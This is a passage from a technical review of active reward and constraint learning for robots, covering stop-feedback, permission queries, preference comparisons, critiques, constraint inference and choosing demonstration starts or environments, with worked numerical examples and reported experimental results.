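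Poletti and colleagues tested their method with a simulated teacher. After 100 rounds of feedback, their agent earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without it. They also showed 100 volunteers nine videos of an agent moving among hazards and asked when they would stop it. For three of the four videos with published timings, the model came close to the volunteers' median time for at least one of the tested values of γ. Letting γ differ from video to video makes a close match easy to get, so this is only weak evidence for the model.

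Stop-feedback lets the person react to a danger nobody had thought to ask about. But the person must watch constantly, and the learner treats silence as a sign of safety even if the person has looked away. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes a compromise in which the learner asks for feedback only on trajectories unlike those it has seen before, and stops asking when no new ones appear.

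### Missing side effects

A robot that changes only what it has permission to change is safe with respect to the features in its model. Suppose it asks whether it may open a door, is told yes, and leaves the door open. If its model has no feature for a cat in the house, the robot cannot ask whether the cat may get out, and it will not detect the escape as a forbidden change. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, point out that specifying a safety constraint means foreseeing every way behaviour could be unsafe. When the robot asks only about a fixed list of features, whoever wrote the list still has to do this.

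SABRE needs no list of side effects, but its class of candidate rules can fail in the same way. Suppose a cleaning robot assumes that the floor is safe beyond some unknown distance from the stairs. Once it learns that driving is safe 2 metres away, every remaining candidate rule classifies driving 3 metres away as safe. If an electrical cord lies there, the robot will drive over it without asking, because it asks only where the candidate rules give different answers. ReQueST can show the person a danger that nobody listed, but only if its model of the world can generate it.

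Permissions may also depend on one another. An owner might allow either the front door or the garden gate to be open, but not both. Zhang and colleagues' main method assumes that each feature is free or locked independently, so two separate permissions would let the robot open both. They suggest adding questions about combinations, which would make the list of possible questions much longer.

### Wrong answers

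Zhang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct. In the first example with the door, the rug and the box, suppose the person gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts after the person says that the door and one of the other two objects are free. The door is actually free with probability 0.95 and the other object with probability 0.966, so the robot makes a forbidden change in about 8 per cent of the cases in which it acts. This risk grows with the number of side effects on the route.

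A false "no" makes the robot take a longer route or give up on a task it could have done, but a false "yes" leads to the harm that the question was meant to prevent. A cautious robot therefore has more reason to double-check a "yes" than a "no". If errors are independent, the probability that the door is free rises from 95 to 99.7 per cent after a second "yes".

In SABRE, one wrong answer permanently eliminates the true rule and voids the safety guarantee. ACOL is designed for noisy answers and can query the same option many times, but averaging removes only random errors. For example, a person who lets the robot cross the carpet because they mistakenly assume its wheels are clean will give the same answer each time it asks.

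## Asking for a judgement on behaviour: comparisons and critiques

A yes-or-no question has to name something, such as a door or a carpet, but much of what people want from a robot is hard to name. A passenger may not be able to state the right distance to the car ahead but can tell which of two rides felt better. The learner can therefore show behaviour and ask for a judgement. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two trajectories, and in a critique, the person marks the good and bad parts of a single trajectory.

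Judgements can also correct for demonstrations that do not reflect what the person wants. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. A learner trained only on their driving would drive more aggressively than they want, however many demonstrations it saw.

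### From a choice to a likelihood

To learn from the answer "A over B", the learner needs the probability of that answer under each candidate reward. Most methods apply the Boltzmann rule to the two options, which gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B | w) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))].

The return R(τ) is usually a weighted sum w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) holds the trajectory's feature totals and w holds the unknown weights. A comparison of two trajectories depends only on the difference between their returns.

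Suppose route A takes 4 steps, two of them close to a person, and route B takes 8 steps and stays clear of everyone. Each step lowers the return by 1, and each step close to a person lowers it by a further w, which is either 1 or 4 with equal probability. A's return exceeds B's by 4 − 2w. With β = 1, the demonstrator picks A with probability 0.88 if w = 1 and 0.02 if w = 4. If the demonstrator picks B, the probability that w = 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.89 by Bayes' rule.

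A binary judgement yields at most one bit of information. A demonstration can yield far more because it is one path out of a great many, but giving one takes skill, especially with a robot arm.

### DemPref

Palan and colleagues combined the two in a method called DemPref. The person first gives one or more demonstrations, which set the learner's initial belief about the weights:

b₀(w) ∝ P(w) exp(β_D w · Σ Φ(τ_D)).

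The sum runs over the demonstrations τ_D, and the prior P(w) is uniform over weight vectors of length at most one. The learner then generates a pair of trajectories, asks which is better, updates its belief with the choice model and repeats.

The formula for b₀ omits the normalising factor Z, which also depends on w. As a result, a feature whose total is the same on every possible trajectory still shifts the belief, although the demonstrator could not influence that total.

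Even so, the initial belief greatly reduced the number of questions needed in simulation. Palan and colleagues measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the match was as close as it was with no demonstration and about 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a Fetch robot arm.

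In a variant called iterated correction, the person chooses among two generated trajectories and their own demonstration, and their choice replaces the demonstration in the next round. This ensures that at least one option is always reasonable. The variant helped most when the initial demonstration was poor. In that case, the driving task took well over 25 queries without iterated correction to match the result of 10 queries with it.

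The person can also rank the options instead of picking a favourite. Ranking three options taught the learner about as much as picking the best of five. This fits the similar number of possible answers, since three options can be ranked in 6 ways (at most 2.58 bits) and a favourite can be picked from five in 5 ways (at most 2.32 bits).

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person used both IRL, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They steered the arm from a keyboard. Afterwards they watched the robot perform in a changed layout under each learned reward. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future training (p = 0.02 for both).

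Palan and colleagues chose the amounts of data so that a simulated person would teach both systems about equally well. Much of the difference is therefore probably due to how hard real people found the keyboard control. In several cases, IRL also put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the robot in the test, the arm did not try to reach the goal.

Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). The program took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, which meant about 11 minutes of waiting over 15 questions. One participant could not work out what they were being asked about the pairs.

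### Pairs the person cannot tell apart

That last complaint leads back to the acquisition function. DemPref chose its pairs by volume removal, which treats the belief as a volume of possible weights and looks for the question whose answer should cut away the most. For two options, the expected volume removed is

2p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the answer "A", averaged over the learner's belief. The score is highest at p = 1/2, when the learner cannot predict the answer at all.

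But an answer can be unpredictable because the options are the same. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that a pair of identical trajectories always maximises the volume removal objective. In the example with w, volume removal scores showing route A twice higher than comparing A with B.

| Pair | P(first option) if w = 1 | P(first option) if w = 4 | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
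|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.66 |
| A and an exact copy of A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

This fault sent Bajgar and colleagues' learner to the jail. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty caused by the person's own randomness, so the identical pair gets the lowest possible score. It also favours questions that are easy to answer, because people answer almost without error when they clearly prefer one option. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast a person wants it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph splits the range in half, but nobody can feel the difference.

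Another remedy is to let the person answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a smallest perceivable difference δ:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))],

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(A) P(B),

where P(B) has the same form as P(A) with the options swapped. With δ = 1, a person who sees two equally good trajectories answers "about equal" with probability 0.46. If one return is higher by 3, the probability falls to 0.10. An identical pair is then no longer the best choice for volume removal, because its three answers are not equally likely.

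In simulations of four tasks, each repeated 100 times, choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, whether or not the extra answer was available. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain queries, particularly early on.

Fifteen people took part in the user studies for a driving task and a task in which a robot tosses an object into baskets, and 12 took part in the study with the real Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain when they saw what each method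 had learned (p < 0.05).

Choosing one question at a time is provably close to optimal for volume removal, but no such guarantee holds for information gain, which is not adaptively submodular. The guarantee is of little use, however, because the volume can shrink without the learner finding out anything. For example, any answer to a question comparing two identical trajectories halves the mass of every candidate weight, which leaves the normalised belief unchanged.

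### When to switch from demonstrations to comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a learner using information gain should collect its demonstrations before it asks for comparisons. The person gives demonstrations unprompted, so they are the same whenever they arrive, but the learner can choose better comparisons once it has seen them.

The proof holds for a single comparison because the learner picks the best question given its belief at the time. For a series, the proof assumes that questions picked one at a time after the demonstration gain at least as much in total as those picked without a demonstration. This is likely but not certain, since picking the best next question does not always lead to the best series.

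Simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons agreed with the theorem. Starting with the demonstration was consistently slightly better than adding it later, and leaving it out was much worse, especially over the first few questions. The simulated demonstration was the best trajectory in a pool of 500,000 queries, so it was far better than most people could give.

The theorem does not specify how many demonstrations to collect. In the simulations by Palan and colleagues, three demonstrations were better than one for landing and, at first, for driving. In the reaching task three were worse than one, probably because good demonstrations were harder to produce there and several poor ones led the learner to assign high probability to the wrong weights. The learner can stop asking for comparisons when no question's expected information gain exceeds a penalty assigned to that question in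 the same units.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with poor demonstrations by repairing the initial belief. Someone who carries a knife across a kitchen may keep it well away from the stove but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The demonstrations then carry good evidence about one feature and misleading evidence about the other. The method approximates the belief by a Gaussian distribution and edits it feature by feature:

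- for features the person controlled well, it keeps the belief;
- for features the person neglected, it discards the belief and starts from a flat one;
- for features that have nothing to do with the task, it pushes the weight towards zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty now lies in the neglected features, so choosing pairs by information gain favours those that differ in these features. Over 20 simulated configurations, behaviour under the learned reward scored 13 per cent higher than with the unedited belief after 5 comparisons, and 11 per cent higher after 10. A study with 12 people also found a significant improvement after 10 comparisons, but the robot in that study had the correct list of neglected features. If the program has to work out the list itself and wrongly includes a well-demonstrated feature, it discards good evidence and needs more comparisons to replace it.

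Other recent work lets learners choose their comparisons in a wider range of problems. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical to sample neural-network reward models, which is necessary for estimating information gain. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) learns a controller's objective from pairs selected for both uncertainty and diversity, and reports that these can outperform random pairs.

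*CRED* (2026) also designs the environment in which the two trajectories take place, whereas earlier methods typically used a fixed one. An earlier paper on the same method, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reports results for 10 simulated users in two navigation tasks. The error in the learned reward was 84 and 97 per cent lower than with the best rival method, but the share of correct actions rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points. In the task with the smaller rise, the policy was already about 90 per cent accurate before the first question, so a much better reward estimate could change few decisions.

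### Marking the good and bad parts of a trajectory

In a comparison, the person judges each trajectory as a whole, even if it begins well and ends badly. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) instead ask the person to divide a trajectory into segments and label each one good or bad. The person doesn't need to know how to control the robot and could do this remotely, for example from a call centre that handles robot problems.

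Their method, ARC, treats each label as a statement about every action in the segment. It takes the probability of a "good" label for action a in state s from the Boltzmann rule, and the probability of a "bad" label is what remains:

P(good | r) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(αQ(s, a′)),

P(bad | r) = 1 − P(good | r).

Here α plays the same role as β. Q counts only what follows from state s, so an action can be good even after a mistake, as long as it is the best action from s.

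The formula is inaccurate when actions tie. If four actions are equally good, it gives each only a 1/4 probability of being labelled good, although a careful critic would label all four good.

To choose a trajectory, ARC goes through these steps.

1. It samples reward functions from its posterior and generates candidate trajectories from their optimal policies. Each candidate then pursues one consistent goal, which makes it easier for a person to judge than a path assembled from the most informative single actions.
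2. For each action on a candidate, it computes how far a "good" label would move the posterior and how far a "bad" label would, and weights the two by how likely each label is. It measures the movement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
3. It assumes that the action gets the label it expects and moves on to the next. Because these assumptions pile up, later actions count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step.
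4. It shows the person the candidate with the highest total.

Cui and Niekum compared ARC with randomly chosen trajectories and with the policy-entropy method of Lopes and colleagues, in which the demonstrator gives the correct action in uncertain states. Each such answer is both an action label and a one-step demonstration, but Cui and Niekum did not compare critiques with complete extra demonstrations. They used 8 × 8 grids with 8 to 48 features, testing 100 grids for each number of features. Each query was for either a critique of a trajectory of up to eight steps or the correct action in each of eight separate states.

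For the same number of queries, ARC lost less reward than random trajectories, but at first it lost more than policy entropy. After 12 queries it had nearly matched policy entropy, and on the grids with fewer features it did better. ARC had less to learn from at first because labelling an action "bad" rules out only that action, while giving the correct action rules out all the others. If four actions are equally likely to be the single best one, learning which is best gives 2 bits, and learning whether a particular one is best gives 0.81 bits on average.

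ARC came out ahead when Cui and Niekum counted effort instead of queries. They counted two units for the roughly two segmentation points that an eight-step trajectory needed, and eight units for eight correct actions. This assumes that finding the point where a trajectory goes wrong is as easy as naming one correct action, and leaves out the time spent watching. The critic was a simulation with perfect knowledge of the reward, so the assumption remains untested. When they corrupted 40 per cent of the labels, ARC did better with a lower α, which makes ARC rely less on each label.

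In a second task, placing an object relative to two others on a table, ARC was better than both alternatives after five queries, even without the adjustment for effort. Cui and Niekum attribute this to the small size of the task and to the fact that, under one of the four reward functions, some states had several equally good actions. The policy-entropy method could learn only one of these actions from each answer.

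On a 5 × 5 grid where ARC asked about one action at a time, a larger reduction in uncertainty again did not mean a larger reduction in regret. Between the first and second answers, the entropy of ARC's belief fell from 232 to 160, but the policy's loss fell only from 32 to 28 per cent. The fourth answer lowered the entropy by just over 1 but removed the remaining loss of 24 per cent.

### Inferring constraints from ranked groups

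Unlike ordinary demonstrations, judgements can cover forbidden behaviour, because the person can judge a violation without committing one. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses such judgements to infer constraints. The person sorts a set of trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. This takes much less work than comparing pairs, because sorting 180 trajectories into three groups of 60 implies 10,800 comparisons between members of different groups.

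The method, PBICRL, assumes that the task's reward is known and adds an unknown penalty:

r(s) = Σ_i (n_i + c_i p_i) φ_i(s).

For each feature φ_i, n_i is the known weight, c_i is 1 if the feature is constrained and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the size of the penalty. Including c_i lets the learner infer that a feature carries no penalty, whereas a method without c_i tends to spread small penalties over unconstrained features.

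Ordinary comparisons reveal little about how large a penalty should be. With β = 1, a difference of 2 in the score already predicts the person's choice with probability 0.88, and doubling the difference raises this only to 0.98. The learner therefore has little reason to distinguish hitting a branch from hitting a pedestrian. PBICRL subtracts a margin m from the better trajectory's score:

P(A over B) = exp(βR̄(A) − m) / [exp(βR̄(A) − m) + exp(βR̄(B))],

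where R̄ is the average reward per step. With m = 6, the difference has to reach 8 before the model predicts the choice with probability 0.88. The person states roughly how the gaps between groups compare, for example that "very bad" is four times as far below "bad" as "bad" is below "good". The program then tries several sets of margins and keeps the one whose learned rewards reproduce these proportions.

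In a simulated navigation task with penalties of 10 and 100, PBICRL correctly identified the two constrained features, and adjusting the margins brought the inferred penalties much closer to the true ones. In two simulated running tasks, it also had to locate an unseen boundary. Its mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, compared with 70 and 103 for an earlier method, which tended to place the boundary near the start. PBICRL took about a sixth of the time, because it doesn't train a new policy for every candidate constraint. But it also received 100 trajectories labelled as bad, while the earlier method received 200 that counted as good, some of which crossed the boundary. Much of the improvement may come from knowing which trajectories were violations.

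Averaging the reward over the steps makes trajectories of different lengths comparable, but it gives short violations less weight in longer trajectories. One collision with a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 10 in a 10-step trajectory and by 1 in a 100-step one. Violations are also penalized rather than forbidden, so a large enough reward can outweigh them.

### A preference is not a permission

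Suppose trajectory A has a danger of 3 and trajectory B a danger of 6, and the person prefers the less dangerous one.

| Highest danger the person accepts | Permitted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | both | A |
| 5 | A only | A |
| 2 | neither | A |

The answer is the same in every row, so it does not narrow down the limit. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the choice model depends only on the difference between two costs. Adding the same amount to every cost changes no answer, though it may push all the trajectories over the limit. In the X and Y example, a person who prefers a path through X to one through Y may think both are acceptable, or may think both are unacceptable and the one through X is less bad.

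A comparison can reveal more if one option is known to be permitted. If the person always ranks permitted behaviour above forbidden behaviour, then anything they prefer to their own demonstration must be permitted too. A trajectory they rank below the demonstration may still be permitted, because they may reject it only for being slow. Iterated correction compares the demonstration with new trajectories, but Palan and colleagues used the answers only to learn a reward.

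The more direct solution is to ask for a separate verdict. In Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the person compares trajectories by cost and also labels each one safe or unsafe. Their method, PbCRL, treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly on the limit. If C is a trajectory's estimated cost measured from that limit, the model gives

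P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C)).

The comparisons put the costs in order, and the labels fix where zero is.

Even a model that orders and labels every trajectory correctly can misjudge whether a policy meets a soft constraint, which limits the average cost. Suppose nine runs out of ten have zero cost and the tenth, in which one collision leads to several more, has a cost of 300. The average is 30, so the policy is unsafe if the limit is 20. A model that estimates the bad run's cost at 100 gets the order and all ten labels right, but its estimated average is 10, so it judges the policy safe. PbCRL therefore trains its model to place unsafe trajectories above the limit by an extra margin, the "dead zone", which stretches the high-cost end of the distribution.

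Li and colleagues tested this on six simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds each. PbCRL's true average cost stayed below the limit in all six, while a version with the standard choice model exceeded it in five. In a task where the robot had to press buttons among obstacles, the limit was 40, and PbCRL's cost was 37.5, compared with 50.8 for the standard version. The dead zone has to be the right size, since doubling it from the best setting made the robot too cautious. The safe and unsafe labels cannot determine that size because they don't show how bad a violation was. During training, PbCRL adjusts the size until the model's predicted rate of violations matches the rate in the labels. The method also assumes that the labels are correct.

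Neither PBICRL nor PbCRL actively selects its queries. PBICRL learns from trajectories that the person has already sorted, and PbCRL requests labels for batches sampled from its current behaviour. Papadimitriou and Brown propose an active version that would use the posterior and the margins to select queries, so that the learner could prioritise severe constraints. A search for active versions published in 2025 or 2026 found none. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* selects queries to learn constraints, but it requests demonstrations rather than judgements.

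An active version would often have to show the person behaviour that may be forbidden, because clearly safe trajectories don't show where the limit lies. Merker and colleagues faced this problem even though they were learning only a reward. They showed participants simulated trajectories because running arbitrary ones on a real robot would be dangerous, and filtering out the unsafe ones would have left only acceptable behaviour to judge. They cite evidence that reward models trained on filtered data score unacceptable behaviour too highly.

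## Asking for a demonstration from a chosen start or in a chosen environment

A person who compares two trajectories can only choose between them, even if both are poor. With a new demonstration, the person can show a better one. The learner can still direct the demonstration by choosing its starting state and, if someone can rearrange the surroundings, its environment.

### One path or several separate actions

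For tasks such as driving, giving a continuous demonstration is more natural than labeling each state. A single demonstration may also pass through several states where the demonstrator's choice is informative.

The demonstrator may take different paths from the same start, so the learner scores a start by averaging over the possible paths. Suppose the learner must infer whether a reliable demonstrator avoids mud and whether they avoid water, and gives each a probability of 1/2, independently. At fork F, the demonstrator chooses between mud and a way round it. Every path from F leads to fork G, where they choose between water and a way round it. From a third state, H, a strong wind carries the demonstrator to F with probability 0.2 and otherwise straight to the goal.

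| Start | What the path would show | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| F | attitude to mud and to water | 2 |
| G | attitude to water | 1 |
| H | both with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing | 0.4 |

If both forks involved mud, F would provide only 1 bit, because the choice at G would repeat the information from the choice at F. Reward-EIG, the information-gain score for learning the reward, accounts for this overlap.

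Bajgar and colleagues state that a path is at least as informative as any single state along it. This is true of states the path is certain to reach, but it can fail for states the path might not reach. In the example, a path from H is less informative than a single action at G.

A learner usually learns more per query from a path than from a single action, but less per action. In earlier experiments, Bajgar and colleagues tested both kinds of query on a 6 × 6 grid with three unknown obstacle rewards and on a 7 × 7 grid with a random reward in every cell. Paths averaged 8.8 steps. The learner did better with one path per query than with one action, but it did best when it could ask for as many separate actions as a path had steps, because it could then choose the state for each action. A path also crosses states where there is little to learn. On the 6 × 6 grid, one action per query did almost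 as well as one path, because nearly all the information came from choices in a few cells.

The better kind of query therefore depends on how much time and effort each requires from the demonstrator. If a driver needs five seconds to take in each frozen scene, nine scenes take 45 seconds, and the driver would perform far more than nine actions in 45 seconds of driving.

Bajgar and colleagues ran the later test on 16 random 8 × 8 grids, with paths of up to five steps and a fairly unreliable demonstrator (β = 2). Any cell could be the start. They compared Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG, which targets regret, with random starts and action entropy, the only earlier score designed for whole paths. Both EIG scores ended with lower uncertainty about the reward and lower regret than action entropy. They did about equally well on both measures, probably because every cell was a possible start.

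### Beyond small grids

These scores all need a posterior. The usual way to estimate it, MCMC sampling, becomes impractical in large or continuous state spaces. Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL (2021) is a faster alternative that fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) tried it but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a replacement called QVIRL. It fits a distribution over the optimal action values Q*(s, a) and derives the rewards from them:

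R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. For example, if an action has a value of 8, the best action in the next state has a value of 10 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 8 − 9 = −1. This takes one subtraction. Going from a reward to the action values requires solving a planning problem, and a method that samples rewards may have to do this for each sample.

In QVIRL, a neural network gives each action value a mean, a standard deviation and a correlation with every other action value. The correlations matter because the value of an action depends on the values that follow it. If the two values in the example each have a standard deviation of 3, the reward has a standard deviation of 4.0 when they are independent and 1.3 when their correlation is 0.9. Training adjusts the network to predict the demonstrator's actions while keeping the implied rewards close to the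 prior. The maximum in the formula does not have a simple distribution, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal one.

Bajgar and colleagues first checked the posterior on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, as they should. AVRIL's contained it in only 52 per cent, so its posterior was far too confident. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an optimal one, the policy learned with QVIRL scored 71, compared with 75 for a policy based on MCMC samples and −22 for AVRIL.

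Bajgar and colleagues then used each posterior to choose queries. On the grids, the learner began with one demonstration and requested up to 30 more, each five steps long, from the starts with the highest Reward-EIG. QVIRL nearly matched MCMC, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10 queries. They attribute AVRIL's plateau to its uncertainty estimates, which changed too little with new data to identify informative starts.

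The larger test was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. Its state consists of eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, so the learner cannot list every state as it can on a grid. The learner again began with one demonstration. For each query, it chose one of 100 candidate starts, and the demonstrator flew 10 steps from there. Over 10 runs, QVIRL did substantially better when it chose starts using Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR, the score based on the risk of large regret, than when it used random starts. Comparing against MCMC was impractical here, so the test shows that choosing starts helped but not how close the choices were to the best possible.

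The demonstrator was a trained program, and the candidate starts came from recorded expert flights. Every query therefore began in a state that a good pilot reaches, so the test does not show whether the method would find rare emergencies. The experiment also required a simulator that can start in any given state, including in mid-air. Someone would have to bring a real vehicle safely to that state before the demonstration.

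QVIRL also had the correct β in these tests. In a separate test on grids, Bajgar and colleagues gave it wrong values of β. With only a few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one, and overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. An active learner often starts with very few demonstrations, so this is a reason to set β low at first.

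Bajgar and colleagues also show how a risk-averse learner can use such a posterior before it asks for a demonstration. On a small grid with one cell of unknown reward, the only demonstration was consistent with both crossing that cell and going round it. The expected return was 8.0 for crossing and 5.2 for going round. When the learner subtracted two standard deviations of the unknown reward from its mean, the value of crossing fell to 2.7, so a risk-averse learner would go round. A demonstration that started just before the unknown cell would show which route the demonstrator prefers.

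### Two rewards that no start can separate

Sometimes no choice of start can distinguish two rewards, because they lead to the same behaviour everywhere in the environment. Suppose a person can leave a lobby by an east or a west corridor. The east corridor leads through a café to the exit, and the west corridor leads through a storeroom to the same exit. One candidate reward gives the person 3 for using the east corridor, and the other gives them 3 for passing through the café. Nothing else carries a reward, and there is no discounting.

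Both rewards give the east route a return of 3 and the west route a return of 0. With β = 1, the person goes east with probability 0.95 under either reward, so even a thousand walks would not be enough to tell the rewards apart. Starting in the café would not help, because there is only one way on from there. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, which here moves a reward of 3 from one step of the route to the next without changing either route's return.

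Now suppose someone moves the café to the west side and the storeroom to the east.

| Building | What earns 3 | Return east | Return west | Probability of going east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | east corridor | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Original | café | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| After the swap | east corridor | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| After the swap | café | 0 | 3 | 0.05 |

One walk in the changed building has an expected information gain of 0.72 bits, compared with 0 in the original. A robot using the wrong reward would behave perfectly in the original building but lose 3 units of reward on every trip in the changed one.

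Closed-off areas cause a similar problem. If a locked door blocks the only way into a room, demonstrations give no evidence about the reward inside, and opening the door may be enough for new demonstrations to provide it. Villin and colleagues cite earlier results that two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. These results do not cover how to choose the environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain.

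### Choosing the environment

Reward-EIG could in principle guide this choice too. Bajgar and colleagues define it for any task setup, including the dynamics, but their experiments varied only the start.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), as Villin and colleagues describe it, the learner looks for the environment where its current reward estimate is likely to do worst and requests a demonstration there. In experiments, this produced rewards that transferred better than those learned in randomly chosen environments, and it took fewer demonstrations. The method has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. Choosing an environment is also slow, because the number of planning problems to solve grows with the number of candidate environments times the number of rounds so far. With 100 candidates, the 50th choice would require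 solving on the order of 5,000 planning problems.

Villin and colleagues' two-phase method has a guarantee and a selection rule that needs less computation. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner chooses from a fixed list of environments with known dynamics. The method suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

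1. **Warm-up.** The learner takes the environments in turn, collects a demonstration in each, and estimates the weights. It doesn't try to pick the best environment yet, because which one is most informative depends on the unknown reward.
2. **Active phase.** The learner uses its current estimate to calculate how much each environment would add to what it already knows. It requests a demonstration in the environment with the highest score, updates the weights and repeats.

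The score starts from the information that an environment provides about a change in the reward, meaning how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour there would respond to a small change of that kind. In the original building, moving some reward from the corridor to the café changes nothing, so the information about this change is zero. In the changed building it is positive. For each environment P, the learner computes

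gain(P) = max over reward changes of (information from P) / (information collected so far).

Suppose the learner is uncertain about two separate aspects of the reward.

| | Information about aspect 1 | Information about aspect 2 | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected so far | 10 | 0.5 | |
| Environment A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Environment B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Environment A provides more information in total, but mostly about something the learner already knows well. The learner therefore picks B, which would double its information about the second aspect.

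Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the learner's possible regret in an environment is bounded by a multiple of that environment's gain. The learner therefore requests demonstrations where its reward estimate might fail most badly. Each demonstration adds information, which lowers the gain of that environment and of others that would provide the same information.

The resulting transfer error is of order 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. An estimate from n noisy observations typically has an error of order 1/√n. Near the true reward, the loss from acting on a slightly wrong estimate grows with the square of that error, which gives 1/n. Apart from logarithmic factors, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound on regret. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. In theory, choosing the environment has an advantage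 over taking turns among them if there are more environments than independent aspects of the reward to learn.

The bound has an extra term if the robot later has to work in an environment that was not on the list. If demonstrations in the listed environments cannot reveal some aspect of the reward, and that aspect affects behaviour in the new environment, part of the error may remain however many demonstrations the robot sees, unless the list is made more varied. For example, a learner that can only request walks in the original building will never find out whether the person likes the corridor or the café, so it may choose wrongly in the changed building.

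A wrong β also adds a permanent error. The bound on this error grows with the square of the mismatch, so doubling the mismatch from 20 to 40 per cent quadruples the bound.

If changing the environment after every demonstration is too slow, the learner can collect several demonstrations at a time. Up to a certain batch size, the guarantee depends only on the total number of demonstrations. The learner can also choose the whole sequence of environments before seeing any demonstrations by calculating the information as if every reward were zero. The error still falls at a rate of about 1/n, but with a much larger constant. This version would suit a demonstrator who is available for only one session.

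### Tests in random worlds and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list contained 10 environments, and the learner received 100 simulated demonstrations, one per round. When all 10 environments revealed the same things about the reward, every method did about equally well. As the environments became more varied, methods that used only one of them did worse than the others.

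The table gives the worst regret over 1,000 environments the learner had not seen in training, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly varied" lists, a reward learned in any one environment transferred poorly to all the others. In the "unevenly varied" lists, some environments were close to each other and others were far from the rest.

| How the learner chose environments | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
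|---|---|---|
| Active from the first query | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One fixed environment, copying actions without a reward | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Compared with taking turns, the two-phase method reduced regret by 7 per cent on the evenly varied lists and by 30 per cent on the unevenly varied lists. On the evenly varied lists, the active rule visited the environments about equally often, as taking turns does. On the unevenly varied lists, it concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to many others and on the one that was least like the rest. With only 10 environments, there were probably more aspects of the reward to learn than environments to choose from, so the theory does not explain the advantage over taking turns.

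Learning a reward is meant to help a robot adapt to new surroundings, and here it helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments. A reward learned in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions there.

The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from a maze task. The learner could choose among 100 mazes of 49 cells each, and the simulated demonstrator earned a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. With 20 demonstrations, the active rule reached the same worst regret as taking turns with 100.

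This fivefold saving comes from the version that selects actively from the first query, and the 1/n guarantee does not apply to that version. The two-phase method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Its warm-up used a third of the 100-demonstration budget, so the learner visited about 33 of the 100 mazes before it began selecting actively. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary and suggest looking for a rule that ends it as soon as the data allow.

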